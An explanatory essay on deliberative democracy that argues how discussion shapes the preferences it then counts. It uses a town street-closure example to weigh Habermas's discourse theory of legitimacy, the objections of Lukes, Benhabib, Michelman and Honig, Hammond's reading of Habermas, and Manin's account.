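# How deliberation shapes the preferences it counts, and whether its outcomes are legitimate

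## Preferences formed by the procedure that counts them

Deliberative democracy is a family of political theories, and now working institutions, based on the idea that people should discuss a public question before they decide it. Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons and may change their minds. Its supporters claim that it leads to better decisions and makes them legitimate, meaning that people have good reason to accept a decision as binding even if they disagree with it. Governments have acted on the idea by convening citizens' assemblies, groups of citizens (usually picked by lot) who meet over several days or weekends, hear evidence and write recommendations. A few AI developers have used related methods to ask the public how their models should behave.

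Discussion changes what people want, which is awkward for the claim that a decision is legitimate because it follows what the participants think after the discussion. If that claim is right, the discussion has helped to produce the standard for judging its own result.

### Two pictures of a democratic decision

In one view of democracy, people arrive with settled preferences and the political system adds them up. A preference here is a person's ranking of the options open to a group, and it may rest on moral judgement as well as self-interest. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, described the goal of politics on this view as the best compromise between "given, and irreducibly opposed, private interests". An older doctrine also starts from a will that already exists. Schumpeter (2006), in *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a chapter first published in 1942, summarised it as the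 belief that the people decide issues by electing representatives who carry out their will. He attacked this doctrine because he thought politicians manufacture much of that will, as advertisers manufacture demand.

Social choice theory, the formal study of how to turn many votes into one decision, belongs to this aggregative picture. Its best-known argument for majority rule is May's theorem, which List (2017) sets out in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*. When a group chooses between two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to the votes cast. None of these conditions concerns how voters formed the preferences behind their votes.

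In the deliberative view, people work out what they want partly by talking to one another. Miller (2003), in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, describes deliberation as open discussion leading to an agreed judgement on policy. In the extreme version, rational discussion would bring everyone to the same preference, leaving nothing to aggregate. Hardly any real organisation achieves this (the Quakers are the usual exception, as List notes), so working institutions tend to have people talk and then vote. Perote-Peña and Piggins (2013), in *A model of deliberative and aggregative democracy*, represent this sequence in a formal model in which people revise their judgements in debate and a rule then aggregates the revised judgements.

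In *Rational Choice, Deliberative Democracy, And Preference Transformation*, Landwehr argues that the main difference between the rational choice and deliberative traditions is what they assume about preferences. A preference is exogenous to a procedure if the person already held it and the procedure only records it. It is endogenous if the procedure that counts it also formed or changed it. The same preference can be exogenous to one procedure and endogenous to another. If a voter makes up her mind at a citizens' assembly in March, her preference is exogenous to the referendum in May.

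Legitimacy also needs to be distinguished from people's belief in it. The sociologist Max Weber used the word for the belief itself, so that a regime was legitimate if its subjects had faith in its authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts this with the normative use, which refers to whether the authority is in fact justified. Surveys measure perceived legitimacy, people's belief that a decision is legitimate, and people can be wrong about that in either direction. Some theorists distinguish the two less sharply. David Beetham, whom the encyclopedia quotes, holds that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of its subjects' beliefs. But this makes legitimacy depend on beliefs, which again raises the question of how people came to hold them.

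### The circularity

The argument has five steps:

1. The outcome of a deliberative procedure is legitimate because it follows the participants' preferences.
2. The preferences in question are those that participants hold after the procedure.
3. The procedure helped to shape those preferences.
4. A different procedure would have shaped different preferences, and could have led to a different outcome.
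5. Each outcome follows the preferences that its own procedure produced. Both therefore pass the test in step 1, and nobody can use that test to tell a good procedure from a bad one.

One can consistently hold that either outcome would have been legitimate, just as either of two candidates might have won a fair election. But the outcome of a rigged procedure would pass the same test. The test is like an exam in which each candidate writes the marking key. Everyone gets full marks, so the marks don't help identify which candidates answered correctly.

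In List's model, deliberation is a function that takes the preferences people bring and returns the preferences they leave with. If *P* is the preferences they bring, *D* is the procedure and *M* is majority rule, then people leave with *D(P)* and the outcome is *M(D(P))*. The test in step 1 compares this outcome with what a majority prefers afterwards, which is also *M(D(P))*, so the two match whatever *D* is. The test does catch an organiser who ignores the final votes, but it can't detect anything wrong with how the organiser got people to vote that way.

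Steps 3 and 4 are empirical, and experiments can measure how far they hold. If every sensible way of running a discussion led people to the same preferences, the circularity would matter little in practice. Step 1 is a philosophical claim that a theorist can give up, as Jürgen Habermas in effect does when he bases legitimacy on the conditions of the discussion.

### A hundred people and one street

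Suppose a town asks 100 residents whether to close its main street to cars. Before any discussion, 60 favour closure and 40 oppose it. The organisers have drafted two briefings, both accurate and both giving each side equal space. One opens with shopkeepers' takings and access for disabled residents. If the residents read and discuss that one, 45 favour closure and 55 oppose it. The other opens with road accidents and air quality. If they read and discuss that one instead, 65 favour closure and 35 oppose it.

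At least 20 of the 100 would vote for closure after the second briefing and against it after the first. Even if the other 80 would vote the same way after either one, the decision would still depend on which briefing the organisers sent out. If 90 residents in each case also said on leaving that the process was fair, the evidence of perceived legitimacy would be the same for both decisions.

Circumstances shaped the figure of 60 too, so it is not automatically the public's will just because the organisers had no hand in it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017) argues in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law* that environmental preferences depend on people's opportunities, shifting social norms and past consumption. If a resident has always driven to the shops because the last bus leaves at six, that has helped shape her view of the street. She may even have limited her wishes to what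 she could get, which philosophers call an adaptive preference.

A second reason to distrust the first figure is that treating it as final means treating all learning as distortion. Landwehr imagines a woman who buys fresh vegetables for the vitamins, learns that frozen ones contain more, and switches. It would be odd to insist that her earlier preference was the real one. The 60 is still worth recording as a baseline that the organisers' briefings had not influenced. Without it, nobody could see that the briefings had changed anyone's preferences.

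Asking the residents afterwards which briefing served them better does not help much either, as a dispute about "nudges" shows. Nudges are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any option, and Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler had defended them as making people better off by their own judgement. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) describes a patient, Thomas, who cannot decide about an operation. His doctor advises him to have it, stressing what he stands to lose otherwise, and he agrees. In a parallel world, the doctor advises against it in the same way, and he again agrees. Thomas is content in both worlds. Sunstein concedes that this criterion gives no basis for choosing between them and that someone must inquire into Thomas's welfare directly. He maintains that it still rules out some nudges. For example, if an employer rearranges the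 canteen to promote salad and a customer dislikes the salad, the nudge has failed.

The economist Robert Sugden, replying in 2018, thought this conceded too little. Thomas's judgement depends on the context in which he makes it, so nobody can use that judgement to pick the context. His contentment also may not last, since he might look at a website with the opposite framing just before the operation and wish he had chosen otherwise. A useful criterion would have to decide between the judgements he makes in different contexts.

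Sugden's point suggests that the town could run a harder test by giving each group the other briefing as well and seeing whose views hold. That would be an improvement, but someone would still have to choose which rival briefings count and in what order people read them. Waiting to see what people regret would not solve the problem either, because regret can change over time. The law article *Anti-Anti-Anti-Paternalism* (2007) describes research in which people who had favoured the present over the future came to regret it, but after enough time, those who had favoured the future were the ones with regrets.

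One might try to tighten the test by laying down formal conditions on how preferences may change. List reports a theorem of his own about such conditions. He asks that the procedure accept any initial set of rankings and return coherent ones, that it preserve any existing unanimity, and that each person's starting view sometimes affect their final view. He adds that people's final views on any pair of options should depend only on the initial views about that pair. With more than two options, the only procedure that meets all the conditions is one in which nobody changes their mind. With two options, a procedure in which everyone adopts the majority's view also qualifies, so the town's 60 to 40 split would become 100 to 0. List thinks the condition about pairs is too strict, because what people learn about one option can properly affect their view of others. A thoughtful exchange of reasons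 may therefore fail conditions that wholesale conformity can pass.

The test lacks a standard that is independent of the procedure. Perote-Peña and Piggins assume that the options have a true ranking, and in their model deliberation succeeds if the group finds it. The organisers of a real assembly have no such ranking to consult. Landwehr looks instead to people's more abstract aims, such as a long life, which tend to remain stable while preferences about particular means change. If deliberation changed these aims too, no outside standard would remain for judging its results, and participants could be manipulated without any chance of noticing. In the town, nearly everyone presumably wants the shops to survive and children to be safe, before and after either briefing. A decision can be checked against these aims, although they do not determine how many lost sales a prevented accident is worth.

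### How discussion changes a preference

Whether a change of mind counts in favour of a procedure depends a good deal on its cause, and there are four main causes.

Information changes what people believe an option will do. Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, treat preferences as the joint product of values and beliefs. Their example is a dispute over the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through a World Heritage area in north-eastern Australia. Two of the camps they identified put the environment first. One wanted the road closed because it believed the road damaged the environment, and the other wanted the road upgraded because it believed this could deal with the runoff and silt. A reliable finding about silt could move someone from one camp to the other without changing her values. Outsiders can check such a finding, but they will have more trouble noticing accurate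 findings that an organiser left out.

Unlike information, reasons change which consideration a person treats as decisive. Landwehr suggests that people first decide which dimension matters, such as price or quality, and then compare options along it. She conjectures that information probably has more effect than reasons do. A reason is harder to check than a fact, but one can at least ask whether the people it persuaded can state it and answer an objection to it.

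Social pressure can change people's preferences without giving them new facts or reasons. They may copy a confident speaker or try not to be the odd one out. List observes that copying opinion leaders could produce the same orderly pattern of preferences that theorists hope to get from a shared understanding of the issue, so one could not tell the two apart from the final votes alone. He also notes that groups of like-minded people sometimes end up more extreme than they began, and that a moderator or a limit on speaking time may alter how people deliberate.

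The fourth channel is framing and the choice of agenda, meaning how organisers or speakers describe the options and which options are considered. Thomas's doctor used framing. The Bloomfield case shows how an agenda can narrow. A four-day citizens' jury of twelve people ranked five options for the road, from sealing it with bitumen to closing it. Niemeyer and Dryzek report that by the end the jurors agreed the choice was effectively between closing the road and all the other options. The jurors narrowed the agenda themselves. If an organiser had offered only those two choices on the first morning, the final question would have been much the same, but far less legitimate.

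In a real meeting, the channels are hard to separate. An expert who speaks first about road accidents supplies a fact, suggests a reason and frames the issue, and her standing makes it uncomfortable to disagree. Researchers can therefore conclude little from the size of a shift in opinion, the easiest thing for an experiment to measure, until they know what caused it.

### The regress and three questions

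The natural remedy is to require fair rules for the discussion, such as balanced briefings, equal speaking time and a neutral moderator, but someone has to decide what counts as balanced. If the town appoints a committee to approve the briefing, someone must appoint the committee. If the residents vote on the briefing, their votes depend on what they have already read, and someone has to choose the drafts they vote on. This leads to a regress, because adopting rules fairly requires a procedure that has rules of its own. Mathematical results do not end the regress, even for the comparatively simple task of counting votes. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings can meet five modest-looking conditions at once. List concludes that no voting rule is best everywhere and that choosing one means trading some virtues for others. In practice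 the regress stops when a parliament, a constitution, a funder or a company simply decides. That decision may be quite defensible, but its defence cannot come from the procedure it set up.

Anyone assessing a particular assembly, poll or consultation can therefore put three questions to it.

1. **What was fixed before people deliberated, and by whom?** This covers the wording of the question, the options, the briefing and the experts, as well as the method of picking participants and the voting rule. It is where the regress stopped in that case, and the answer usually has a name attached.

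2. **Which opinions changed, and through what?** An answer needs a record of opinion from before the discussion, and preferably a control group, meaning comparable people who answer the same survey but do not deliberate. It also needs some evidence about the channel.

3. **Who outside the procedure could reject the result?** The discussion did not form outsiders' opinions, so their refusal is a test that the procedure could actually fail. *Democracy Before, In, and After Schumpeter* accepts Schumpeter's complaint that people's preferences are too messy and manipulable to ground a common will, and proposes adding constitutional constraints and means of contesting decisions to his purely electoral democracy. For a citizens' assembly, the body with power to reject might be a parliament, a court or the voters in a referendum. Their opinions have a history too, and they may refuse a good recommendation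 for bad reasons, so it matters whether they must give reasons and whether anyone can ask them to think again.

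## Habermas's discourse theory of legitimacy

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas tried to explain how discussion can make a decision legitimate even though it changes what people want. He used "legitimacy" in its normative sense, to mean "a political order's worthiness to be recognized". The Heritage Foundation's *Morality and Modernity* quotes this definition while criticising him.

Habermas bases legitimacy on the conditions under which people deliberate, not on the preferences they hold afterward. To show that these conditions are more than his own taste, he argues that people commit themselves to them whenever they try to convince one another of anything.

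### What people take for granted when they argue

Suppose a shopkeeper in the town tells a neighbour that closing the main street would be unfair because she would lose a third of her customers. In Habermas's terms, she raises three validity claims: that the figure is true, that the standard of fairness she appeals to is right, and that she means what she says. She implicitly commits herself to answering the neighbour if he challenges any of these. Baynes (2026) explains in *Habermas's Case for Democracy* that a speaker who asserts or promises something treats the hearer as free to accept or reject it for reasons of his own. Threatening to report the neighbour to his landlord might get the shopkeeper his support, but it would not convince him.

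Most conversation never gets as far as a challenge, because people share enough assumptions to get by. When those assumptions break down, they can switch to what Habermas calls discourse, in which they give reasons for and against a disputed claim in order to reach agreement again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he finds three levels of rules in this activity. Participants must not contradict themselves. They must say only what they believe, and justify it when someone asks (or explain why they won't). The third level protects the discussion from coercion and inequality, and here Habermas gives a sample that he took from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

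1. Anyone able to speak and act may take part.
2. Anyone may question any claim, introduce any claim, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
3. No coercion, from inside or outside the discussion, may stop anyone from using these rights.

Habermas identifies such rules by looking for a performative contradiction, which occurs when what people say clashes with what they must assume in order to say it. The standard example is "It is raining but I don't believe it". The council would commit one if it announced that it had convinced the town of the case for closure by keeping the shopkeepers out of the hall. It might have silenced or outvoted the shopkeepers, but it couldn't claim to have convinced the town, since convincing people involves letting them object. A sceptic who argues against the rules is in a similar position, because he too wants others to accept his conclusion on its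 merits.

People can presuppose these conditions while knowing that they don't fully hold. People at a meeting know that some of them are shy and that the meeting must end at nine, but they still carry on as though the better argument could win. If they later learn that someone took a bribe or withheld a document, they see that as a reason to reopen the question.

### The discourse principle and the universalization principle

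Habermas builds two principles on this account of argument. In close paraphrase:

- (D), the discourse principle: a norm of action is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it when taking part in rational discourse.
- (U), the universalization principle: a norm is valid if and only if everyone concerned could jointly and freely accept the effects that its general observance would foreseeably have on each person's interests and values.

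In its later form, (D) covers legal norms as well as moral ones and leaves open what kind of argument would produce the agreement. (U) is the rule for moral argument. Both concern agreement for reasons that each person finds convincing. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, contrasts such agreement with a contract, which each party accepts for self-interested reasons. If the council pays the shopkeepers to drop their objection, both sides may be content, but the shopkeepers need not think closing the street is right.

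(U) is Habermas's reworking of Immanuel Kant's test for moral rules, which asks whether I could will that everyone act on my rule. I can carry out Kant's test alone. Habermas thinks Kant could trust the lone reasoner only because he assumed that people's lives and interests were much alike. Where people live very differently, I am likely to imagine their situations wrongly, so they need to be there to correct me.

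In 1983 Habermas hoped to derive (U) logically from the rules of discourse and a thin idea of what it means to justify a norm. Hardly anyone believes that the derivation works, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy even his followers doubt it, with one possible exception. Courts illustrate the gap. A judge must hear both parties, but nobody infers that a sound verdict has to be acceptable to both. Likewise, a duty to let everyone speak does not imply that a valid norm is one that everyone could accept. Habermas later started from (D) and put (U) forward "abductively", as the proposal that makes the best sense of how people argue about morality. This is a reasonable way to defend (U), but the defence then depends on how well (U) compares with competing principles, and a sceptic can reject it without contradicting himself.

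### Needs and the words for them

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes two views of politics that he opposed from early in his career. According to decisionism, values are subjective and argument cannot settle conflicts between them, so leaders must either pick among them or add them up. Under technocracy, experts work out how to achieve goals that nobody debates, such as growth or security. On both views, what people want is fixed before politics begins, and argument cannot change it.

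Habermas thinks people understand their own needs through values and words they share with others. Because these are shared, other people can criticise them, and one person can't easily revise them alone. When people argue about a norm under (U), he writes, they "must be willing to revise their descriptions of themselves and others".

The resident who drives to the shops because the last bus leaves at six tells the meeting that she needs to park on the main street. When someone asks why, she mentions the bus, and it becomes clear that she actually needs a way home in the evening. She may now prefer a new option, closing the street and running a later bus, to either of those she started with. Discussion has changed her ranking of the options by giving her a better description of a need she already had. It might also change what she values. If she sees her car as proof that she has done well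 in life, someone may ask whether that is worth a street full of traffic, and she may come to doubt that it is.

People bring their preferences to the discussion, where rule 2 protects their right to express them and (U) requires everyone to consider them. Participants can then criticise the way people have interpreted their needs, so Habermas regards a change of preference as part of the process, not a defect. A preference that remains unchanged has no special authority, since it may rest on a poor interpretation that nobody questioned.

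The one safeguard against other people telling the resident what she really needs is that nobody can say "yes" or "no" on another participant's behalf. This stops the group from overruling her, but a persuasive group could still talk her into a false description of herself. Landwehr wanted to guard against such manipulation by checking results against people's more abstract aims, such as a long life, which she expected to stay stable. Habermas lets discussion revise even these aims, so only the conditions of the discussion could stay fixed.

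### From morality to law

(U) would not settle whether to close the street. Habermas divides practical questions into pragmatic ones about how to reach a goal, ethical ones about what a good life is for a person or community, and moral ones about what is equally in everyone's interest. Closing the street raises all three. How much trade the shops would lose is a pragmatic question, what kind of town the residents want is an ethical one, and whether it is fair to cut off disabled residents is a moral one.

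Habermas therefore offers a third principle for laws, the democratic principle, which holds that a statute is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a legally established process of discussion and law-making. Pragmatic and ethical reasons count as well as moral ones, as do fair compromises, but a legitimate law must not contradict valid moral norms. *Between Facts and Norms* (published in German in 1992 and in English in 1996) derives the principle by applying (D) to the form of modern law. It derives a set of basic rights in the same way: equal liberties, membership of a legal community, access to legal remedies, political participation, and living conditions that let people use the other four rights.

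The rights and the democratic process depend on each other, which Habermas calls their co-originality. Citizens can't deliberate freely without liberties, but those liberties are indeterminate until citizens have deliberated and worked out what treating people equally means in practice. Critics have doubted that such a thin principle can yield a long list of rights. According to the encyclopedia, Baynes replies that the modern form of law already has a good deal of content, because it has to coordinate people who no longer share a tradition.

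The book also divides democratic politics into two levels, informal public opinion and formal legislation. People form public opinion in associations, the press, protests and conversation, with no agenda and no power to decide. At the formal level, parliament debates under legal rules and takes binding decisions, with courts and the administration around it. Habermas relies mainly on the informal level to discover new problems. When things go well, arguments that have survived public criticism pass into parliament through what he calls sluices, and parliament turns them into law. *Habermas, the Last Towering Philosopher and Public Intellectual of Our Era*, an obituary, adds that he wanted courts to keep these channels open without imposing their own values.

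Influence should run from the public to those in power. It runs the wrong way when a government or company manufactures an opinion and then cites it as public support. Habermas knew how easily this happens. His first book, published in 1962, described how public relations had turned a critical public into an audience that applauds decisions already made. He concluded that democracy should protect the places where citizens form their opinions, unlike Schumpeter, who thought it should ask less of citizens. But Habermas is vague about how this would work. The political theorist William Scheuerman objects that he never explains where or how public arguments turn into administrative power within institutions.

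According to Baynes, legitimacy on this account comes from the expectation that institutions of this design will produce reasonable outcomes, not from tracking the majority's will. That expectation can turn out to be wrong in any particular case. A majority vote, then, only pauses the argument, and the minority accepts the result for the time being, provided that it can keep trying to change the majority's mind.

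### Whether this escapes the circularity

Habermas applies his test to the procedure itself, so a rigged procedure can fail it, which was impossible under step 1. It matters just as much to him that neither the organisers nor the participants chose the standard. The moral point of view is, in his words, "not at our disposal", and he finds it in the structure of argument. This would also stop the regress. A committee has to adopt its timetable, but anyone who debates whether to adopt the rules of argument is already relying on them, so nobody has to adopt them.

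On this view, discussion still helps to make the result correct. If everyone agrees that the road is dangerous, their agreement is evidence of the danger but does not affect it. By contrast, Habermas holds that when everyone agrees on a norm under the right conditions, their agreement helps to make the norm valid. He therefore accepts that a procedure can shape the preferences it counts, and even help to make its own result correct, but he denies that it can create its own standard of fairness.

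In the town, a majority opposed closure after one briefing and supported it after the other, and Habermas would not accept either majority without further scrutiny. The difference seems to come from the order and emphasis of the material, and order is not a reason for or against closure. If residents who had read about the shops first could raise the accidents and get a proper hearing, and the others could do the same for the shops, the two groups' views ought to move closer together. Sugden's criticism suggested giving each group the other briefing as well, and rule 2 in effect requires something similar. If the groups stayed just as far apart after considering all the same arguments, that would suggest something other than argument was influencing at least one of them.

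The rules of discourse also apply to choices the organisers made in advance. A resident could propose closing the street only at weekends, even though neither briefing mentions that option. Delivery drivers, and people on the parallel road that would take the diverted traffic, could complain that the decision affects them and nobody invited them. None of this depends on how the 100 residents voted, so the standard, unlike the one in step 1, is independent of the vote.

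It does not show which of the two votes was nearer the truth. The gap might also persist without any unfairness, because people can hear all the arguments and still weigh trade against safety differently. Habermas allows for a compromise or a majority vote in such a case, and then either decision could be legitimate. His theory improves on step 1 by excluding rigged procedures while permitting more than one fair result, provided that someone can tell whether the conditions held. That is hard for participants to judge, because a resident steered by a briefing without noticing will report that nobody pressured her.

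### Actual and hypothetical agreement

(D) requires that everyone affected *could* agree to a norm. Habermas wants real people to hold real discussions and to judge the results by ideal conditions. Actual agreement is not enough, because then any norm could be made valid by manipulating a crowd into accepting it. Real discussion is still needed, because if hypothetical agreement were enough, a philosopher could work out alone what everyone would accept.

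Lukes (1982), in *Of Gods and Demons*, argued that this middle position is unstable. Habermas had claimed that practical questions "admit of truth", which people can establish by reaching a consensus under the right conditions. Lukes objected that actual people will not reach one, because they have different interests and ideas of a good life. Idealised people, who are rational and free of every distorting influence, may well do so, but because the theorist has built them to agree, their consensus reflects only the theorist's assumptions.

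The best reply is that Habermas idealises the situation but not the people in it. They keep their own interests and their right to say no, and the theorist does not calculate the answer for them. Habermas criticised the American philosopher John Rawls on this point, for designing the norms of a good society "on the drafting table" and then measuring real societies against them.

The reply works only up to a point, because some of the conditions are requirements on the participants themselves. They must be sincere, see the question from everyone else's position and be willing to revise how they describe themselves. A car owner who refuses to do any of this is not taking part in discourse in Habermas's sense. As Lukes feared, the more of these virtues the theory requires, the more of the agreement comes from them.

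Some people affected by a norm can't take part in discussing it. A norm about pollution, for example, affects people who have not been born, so participants have to imagine their point of view and speak for them. Habermas permits this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people could then discuss a norm on behalf of everyone it affects, and it is hard to see how their discussion would be much better than one careful person thinking alone. The objection is stronger for some questions than others. Guessing what the delivery drivers think about the street would be a poor substitute for telephoning them, but participants can only guess what future generations would think.

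The philosopher Christopher McMahon finds a related ambiguity in (U). It might require a joint judgement, with everyone holding back until all the others have given their view. Nobody then has her own grounds for thinking the norm valid, and the group's verdict rests only on itself, which is the circularity again. Or (U) might require each person to judge the norm independently and find that the others agree. This avoids the circularity, but the agreement then mostly confirms what each person already had reason to believe. This reading brings the theory close to those of writers such as David Estlund, who look for a standard of correctness outside the procedure.

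Bohman (1994), in *Complexity, Pluralism, and the Constitutional State*, thinks the requirement that *all* citizens could agree to a law is too strong, and would require only the agreement of a majority that has deliberated. Baynes's reading makes the requirement easier to meet, because citizens can accept that a process tends to produce reasonable laws while voting against a particular one.

The test withstands these objections best when it is used to show that an agreement is defective. A critic can do this by pointing to a person the organisers left out or an argument they suppressed, without knowing what ideal people would have decided. But nobody can certify that an agreement has fully met the ideal conditions.

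### Whether the premises already contain the morality

The philosopher Seyla Benhabib, who is broadly sympathetic to Habermas's project, made a different objection in the 1980s. Habermas claims to find his rules in the activity of arguing, but rules that give everyone an equal voice and forbid coercion already look like moral principles. If so, his argument assumes the moral principles it is supposed to justify.

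A council of aristocrats could argue with one another sincerely, listen to every objection from a fellow aristocrat and never consult a peasant. They would not seem to be contradicting themselves. They lack the belief that peasants are their equals, and someone who doesn't already hold that belief may not be able to derive it from the practice of argument.

Habermas answers that argument "of its very nature points beyond all particular forms of life". An aristocrat who offers a reason claims that it is a good one, not merely one that will satisfy his friends. A peasant might know something that refutes it, so he weakens his claim to have justified anything if he refuses to hear her. This is a strong argument for listening to outsiders. But the aristocrat could accept it, question the peasants closely about harvests and drainage, and still give their interests no weight when he decides. The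 conclusion that he should count their interests equally requires a further premise.

Benhabib openly supplies the premise by basing (D) on two moral principles, "universal respect" and "egalitarian reciprocity", and she would drop (U) as unnecessary. Habermas never quite accepted this, though the encyclopedia notes that he kept adding stronger premises to his own justification and interprets this as a tacit admission of failure.

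Benhabib's version deals well with the circularity, because the residents' discussion did not produce the standard of equal respect and anyone can use that standard to criticise the discussion. But defenders of this version can no longer claim that everyone who argues has accepted the standard. Geuss (2019), replying in *Presuppositions* to Benhabib's defence of Habermas, grants that we all make countless presuppositions in everyday life, but asks "who exactly is 'we'?" The philosopher Amy Allen objects more specifically that Habermas's case for (D) and (U) relies on a story of modernisation that places Europe ahead of the rest of the world. A defender can answer that people in many places have demanded equal respect from European powers, but that argument is about morality and history rather than the logic of speech.

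### Michelman's regress and the constitution as a project

The democratic principle refers to a law-making process that the law itself sets up. The American legal scholar Frank Michelman saw that this can lead to a regress. The laws of a democracy are legitimate because citizens made them by a legitimate procedure, which the constitution lays down. For the constitution to be legitimate too, the assembly that wrote it must have followed a legitimate procedure. Since a founding assembly can't make its own rules legitimate, some earlier body must have laid them down. The rules of argument don't help much, because they don't specify how many delegates each region should send or what majority the assembly needs.

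Habermas replied in 2001 that the regress looks fatal only if one expects the founders to have settled everything. He proposed seeing a constitution as a project that begins at a definite time and that each later generation continues. The founders' procedure may have been badly flawed. For example, no women or enslaved people sat in the convention that drafted the United States constitution. But the document contained principles that the excluded and their allies could later use to challenge the exclusion. On this view, legitimacy depends on whether citizens can keep correcting the system of rights. *Between Facts and Norms* had already described the making of a constitution as "ongoing".

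This reply fails if a constitution has to cross a threshold of legitimacy before anyone may rely on it, because nobody was then entitled to make the first correction. It works better if legitimacy comes in degrees, since an unfair founding would then be a reason to reform the constitution without depriving every later decision of legitimacy.

The political theorist Bonnie Honig was not satisfied with Habermas's and Benhabib's efforts to resolve such paradoxes. In *Between Decision and Deliberation*, Honig (2007) examines those efforts and adds a third paradox, from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Social Contract*. In a later book, quoted in the blog post *Bonnie Honig on the Promises of the Paradox of Politics*, she writes that a people must be well formed to make good laws, but that it takes good laws to form such a people, which leaves unclear where the first good laws would come from. She compares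 Habermas's account to a bildungsroman, a novel in which a young hero makes mistakes and grows up.

The comparison identifies a weakness in his reply. Calling a later change a correction requires already knowing what counts as an improvement, and the people who call it one grew up under the constitution they are judging. A nation that had taken a different path might look back with equal satisfaction. It would be in the same position as Thomas, the patient who is content with whichever advice his doctor gave him.

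Habermas has an answer for part of this history. Giving the vote to people who had none brings a system closer to rule 1, and we can see that without relying on the later generation's approval. His answer is weaker where both sides accept the same basic rights but disagree about what they mean, as often happens with property or abortion. Each side can then describe its own victory as completing the project, and the rules of argument don't determine which is right.

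### Ideal conditions and real meetings

No meeting satisfies the three rules, because meetings have a closing time and a limited number of seats, and usually somebody has chosen the question. Habermas never expected one to. Bohman reports that Habermas refused to apply his ideal conditions directly to institutions, and that he faulted Rousseau for confusing a principle of legitimacy with a proposal for organising government. His colleague Karl-Otto Apel argued similarly, in a chapter of *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (Benhabib and Dallmayr 1990), that one can defend communicative ethics without describing a better world for people to build.

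Many who took up the theory have nevertheless treated the conditions as a specification. Hammond (2025), in *Deliberative Democracy Without Deliberation*, describes how researchers score parliamentary debates against them and how the organisers of citizens' assemblies try to meet them one by one, using selection by lot for equality, briefings for reasons, and trained facilitators for fairness. AI researchers have named a system for mediating group discussions the Habermas Machine. Hammond believes that treating the conditions as a specification misreads Habermas, who himself called it a "persistent misunderstanding" to read the ideal speech situation (his early name for the conditions) in this way.

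In Hammond's reading, Habermas offers a theory of political culture. Citizens believe in norms of equality and open argument that their society has never fully lived up to, so they criticise decisions, object to hidden power and refuse to let any settlement become final. The purpose is to resist domination, including the kind that people don't notice because an ideology has made the existing order seem natural. An assembly may do little for this purpose. Habermas wrote that formal bodies that convene to negotiate an agenda are better at dealing with problems than at discovering them. Hammond applies this to citizens' assemblies and adds that their sponsors' interests tend to drive them. Habermas also wrote that democratic procedure "must be embedded in contexts it cannot itself regulate". An assembly without such a context might even do harm, by making an order that nobody has seriously challenged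 look as though the public had approved it.

This reading helps defend Habermas against critics such as the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argues that no discussion is free of power and that aiming at a rational consensus only hides that power. If Habermas wants permanent public dissent, he and Mouffe disagree much less.

This reading also has a weakness, because Hammond locates democracy in what citizens expect and how they see themselves, which schools, parties and the media help to shape. A contented public might wrongly believe that its politics are open to argument, so the difference between legitimacy and perceived legitimacy matters as much here as in an exit survey. Habermas conceded late in life that his model needs a recognisable connection between what the public argues about and what governments do, and Baynes reports that critics doubt whether it can survive on commercial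 social media.

A theory of culture also gives organisers little guidance on how to run a meeting. They can learn from it that a well-run discussion is not enough, and that people outside the room need ways to contest both the question and the answer. In the town, the shopkeepers' association might publish its own briefing and demand a third option on the ballot. The vote's legitimacy would then depend partly on whether the council had to respond.

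## Rival accounts of what makes the outcome legitimate

Habermas responded to the circularity by judging legitimacy by the conditions of the discussion instead of its result. Other theorists reject different steps of the argument, while some sceptics accept that discussion shapes preferences and treat this as an objection to it. These accounts differ most clearly in how they judge a fair discussion that reaches a bad result.

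Suppose the town holds its meeting again, with 100 residents and a single briefing that covers trade and safety in equal depth. Both sides approve the briefing, everyone gets time to speak and nobody lies. But a clerk has misplaced a decimal point in one table, so it shows that shops in a similar town lost 30 per cent of their takings after its main street closed, instead of 3 per cent. Nobody notices, and the residents vote 58 to 42 against closure. With the right figure, they would have voted 60 to 40 in favour. As far as anyone in the room can tell, the meeting met all of Habermas's conditions.

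### Manin: forming a will

Step 1 of the circularity rests legitimacy on the participants' preferences. The French political theorist Bernard Manin rejected this step in *On Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay that appeared in English in 1987. He writes that the source of legitimacy "is not the predetermined will of individuals" but the process that forms it, "deliberation itself" (quoted in Saward 2000, *Less than meets the eye*).

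Manin's main target was Rousseau, who thought that citizens already share a general will and that a proper vote reveals it. For Manin, the will that matters is the one each person forms after hearing the arguments, so there is no earlier will for the outcome to match. He considered the outcome legitimate because everyone could take part in the discussion that led to it. Niesen (2025), reviewing a collection of Manin's essays, stresses that Manin expected much less from argument than Habermas did. Manin did not expect argument to show which norms are right, and he left each citizen to draw her own conclusions.

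Manin can therefore accept that the procedure shapes preferences and still fault a procedure that shut people out. He had more trouble explaining why the majority should then get its way. In 1987 he argued that greater support for a proposal reflects the greater strength of the arguments for it. But as Niesen explains, he meant strength as an empirical matter and did not claim that the stronger arguments were closer to the truth. The winning side then has the stronger arguments whatever made them persuasive, so deliberation is again judged by the preferences it shaped. Manin eventually concluded that deliberation does not itself require majority rule, and that the choice of decision rule depends on what people want the deliberation to do.

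Manin's later essays deal with how discussion fails. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and a polite conversation may never challenge those beliefs. He wanted speakers to attack each other's proposals in front of an audience, as orators did in ancient Athens. If a proposal had no opponents, he thought someone should argue against it anyway, like the devil's advocate the Catholic Church used to appoint.

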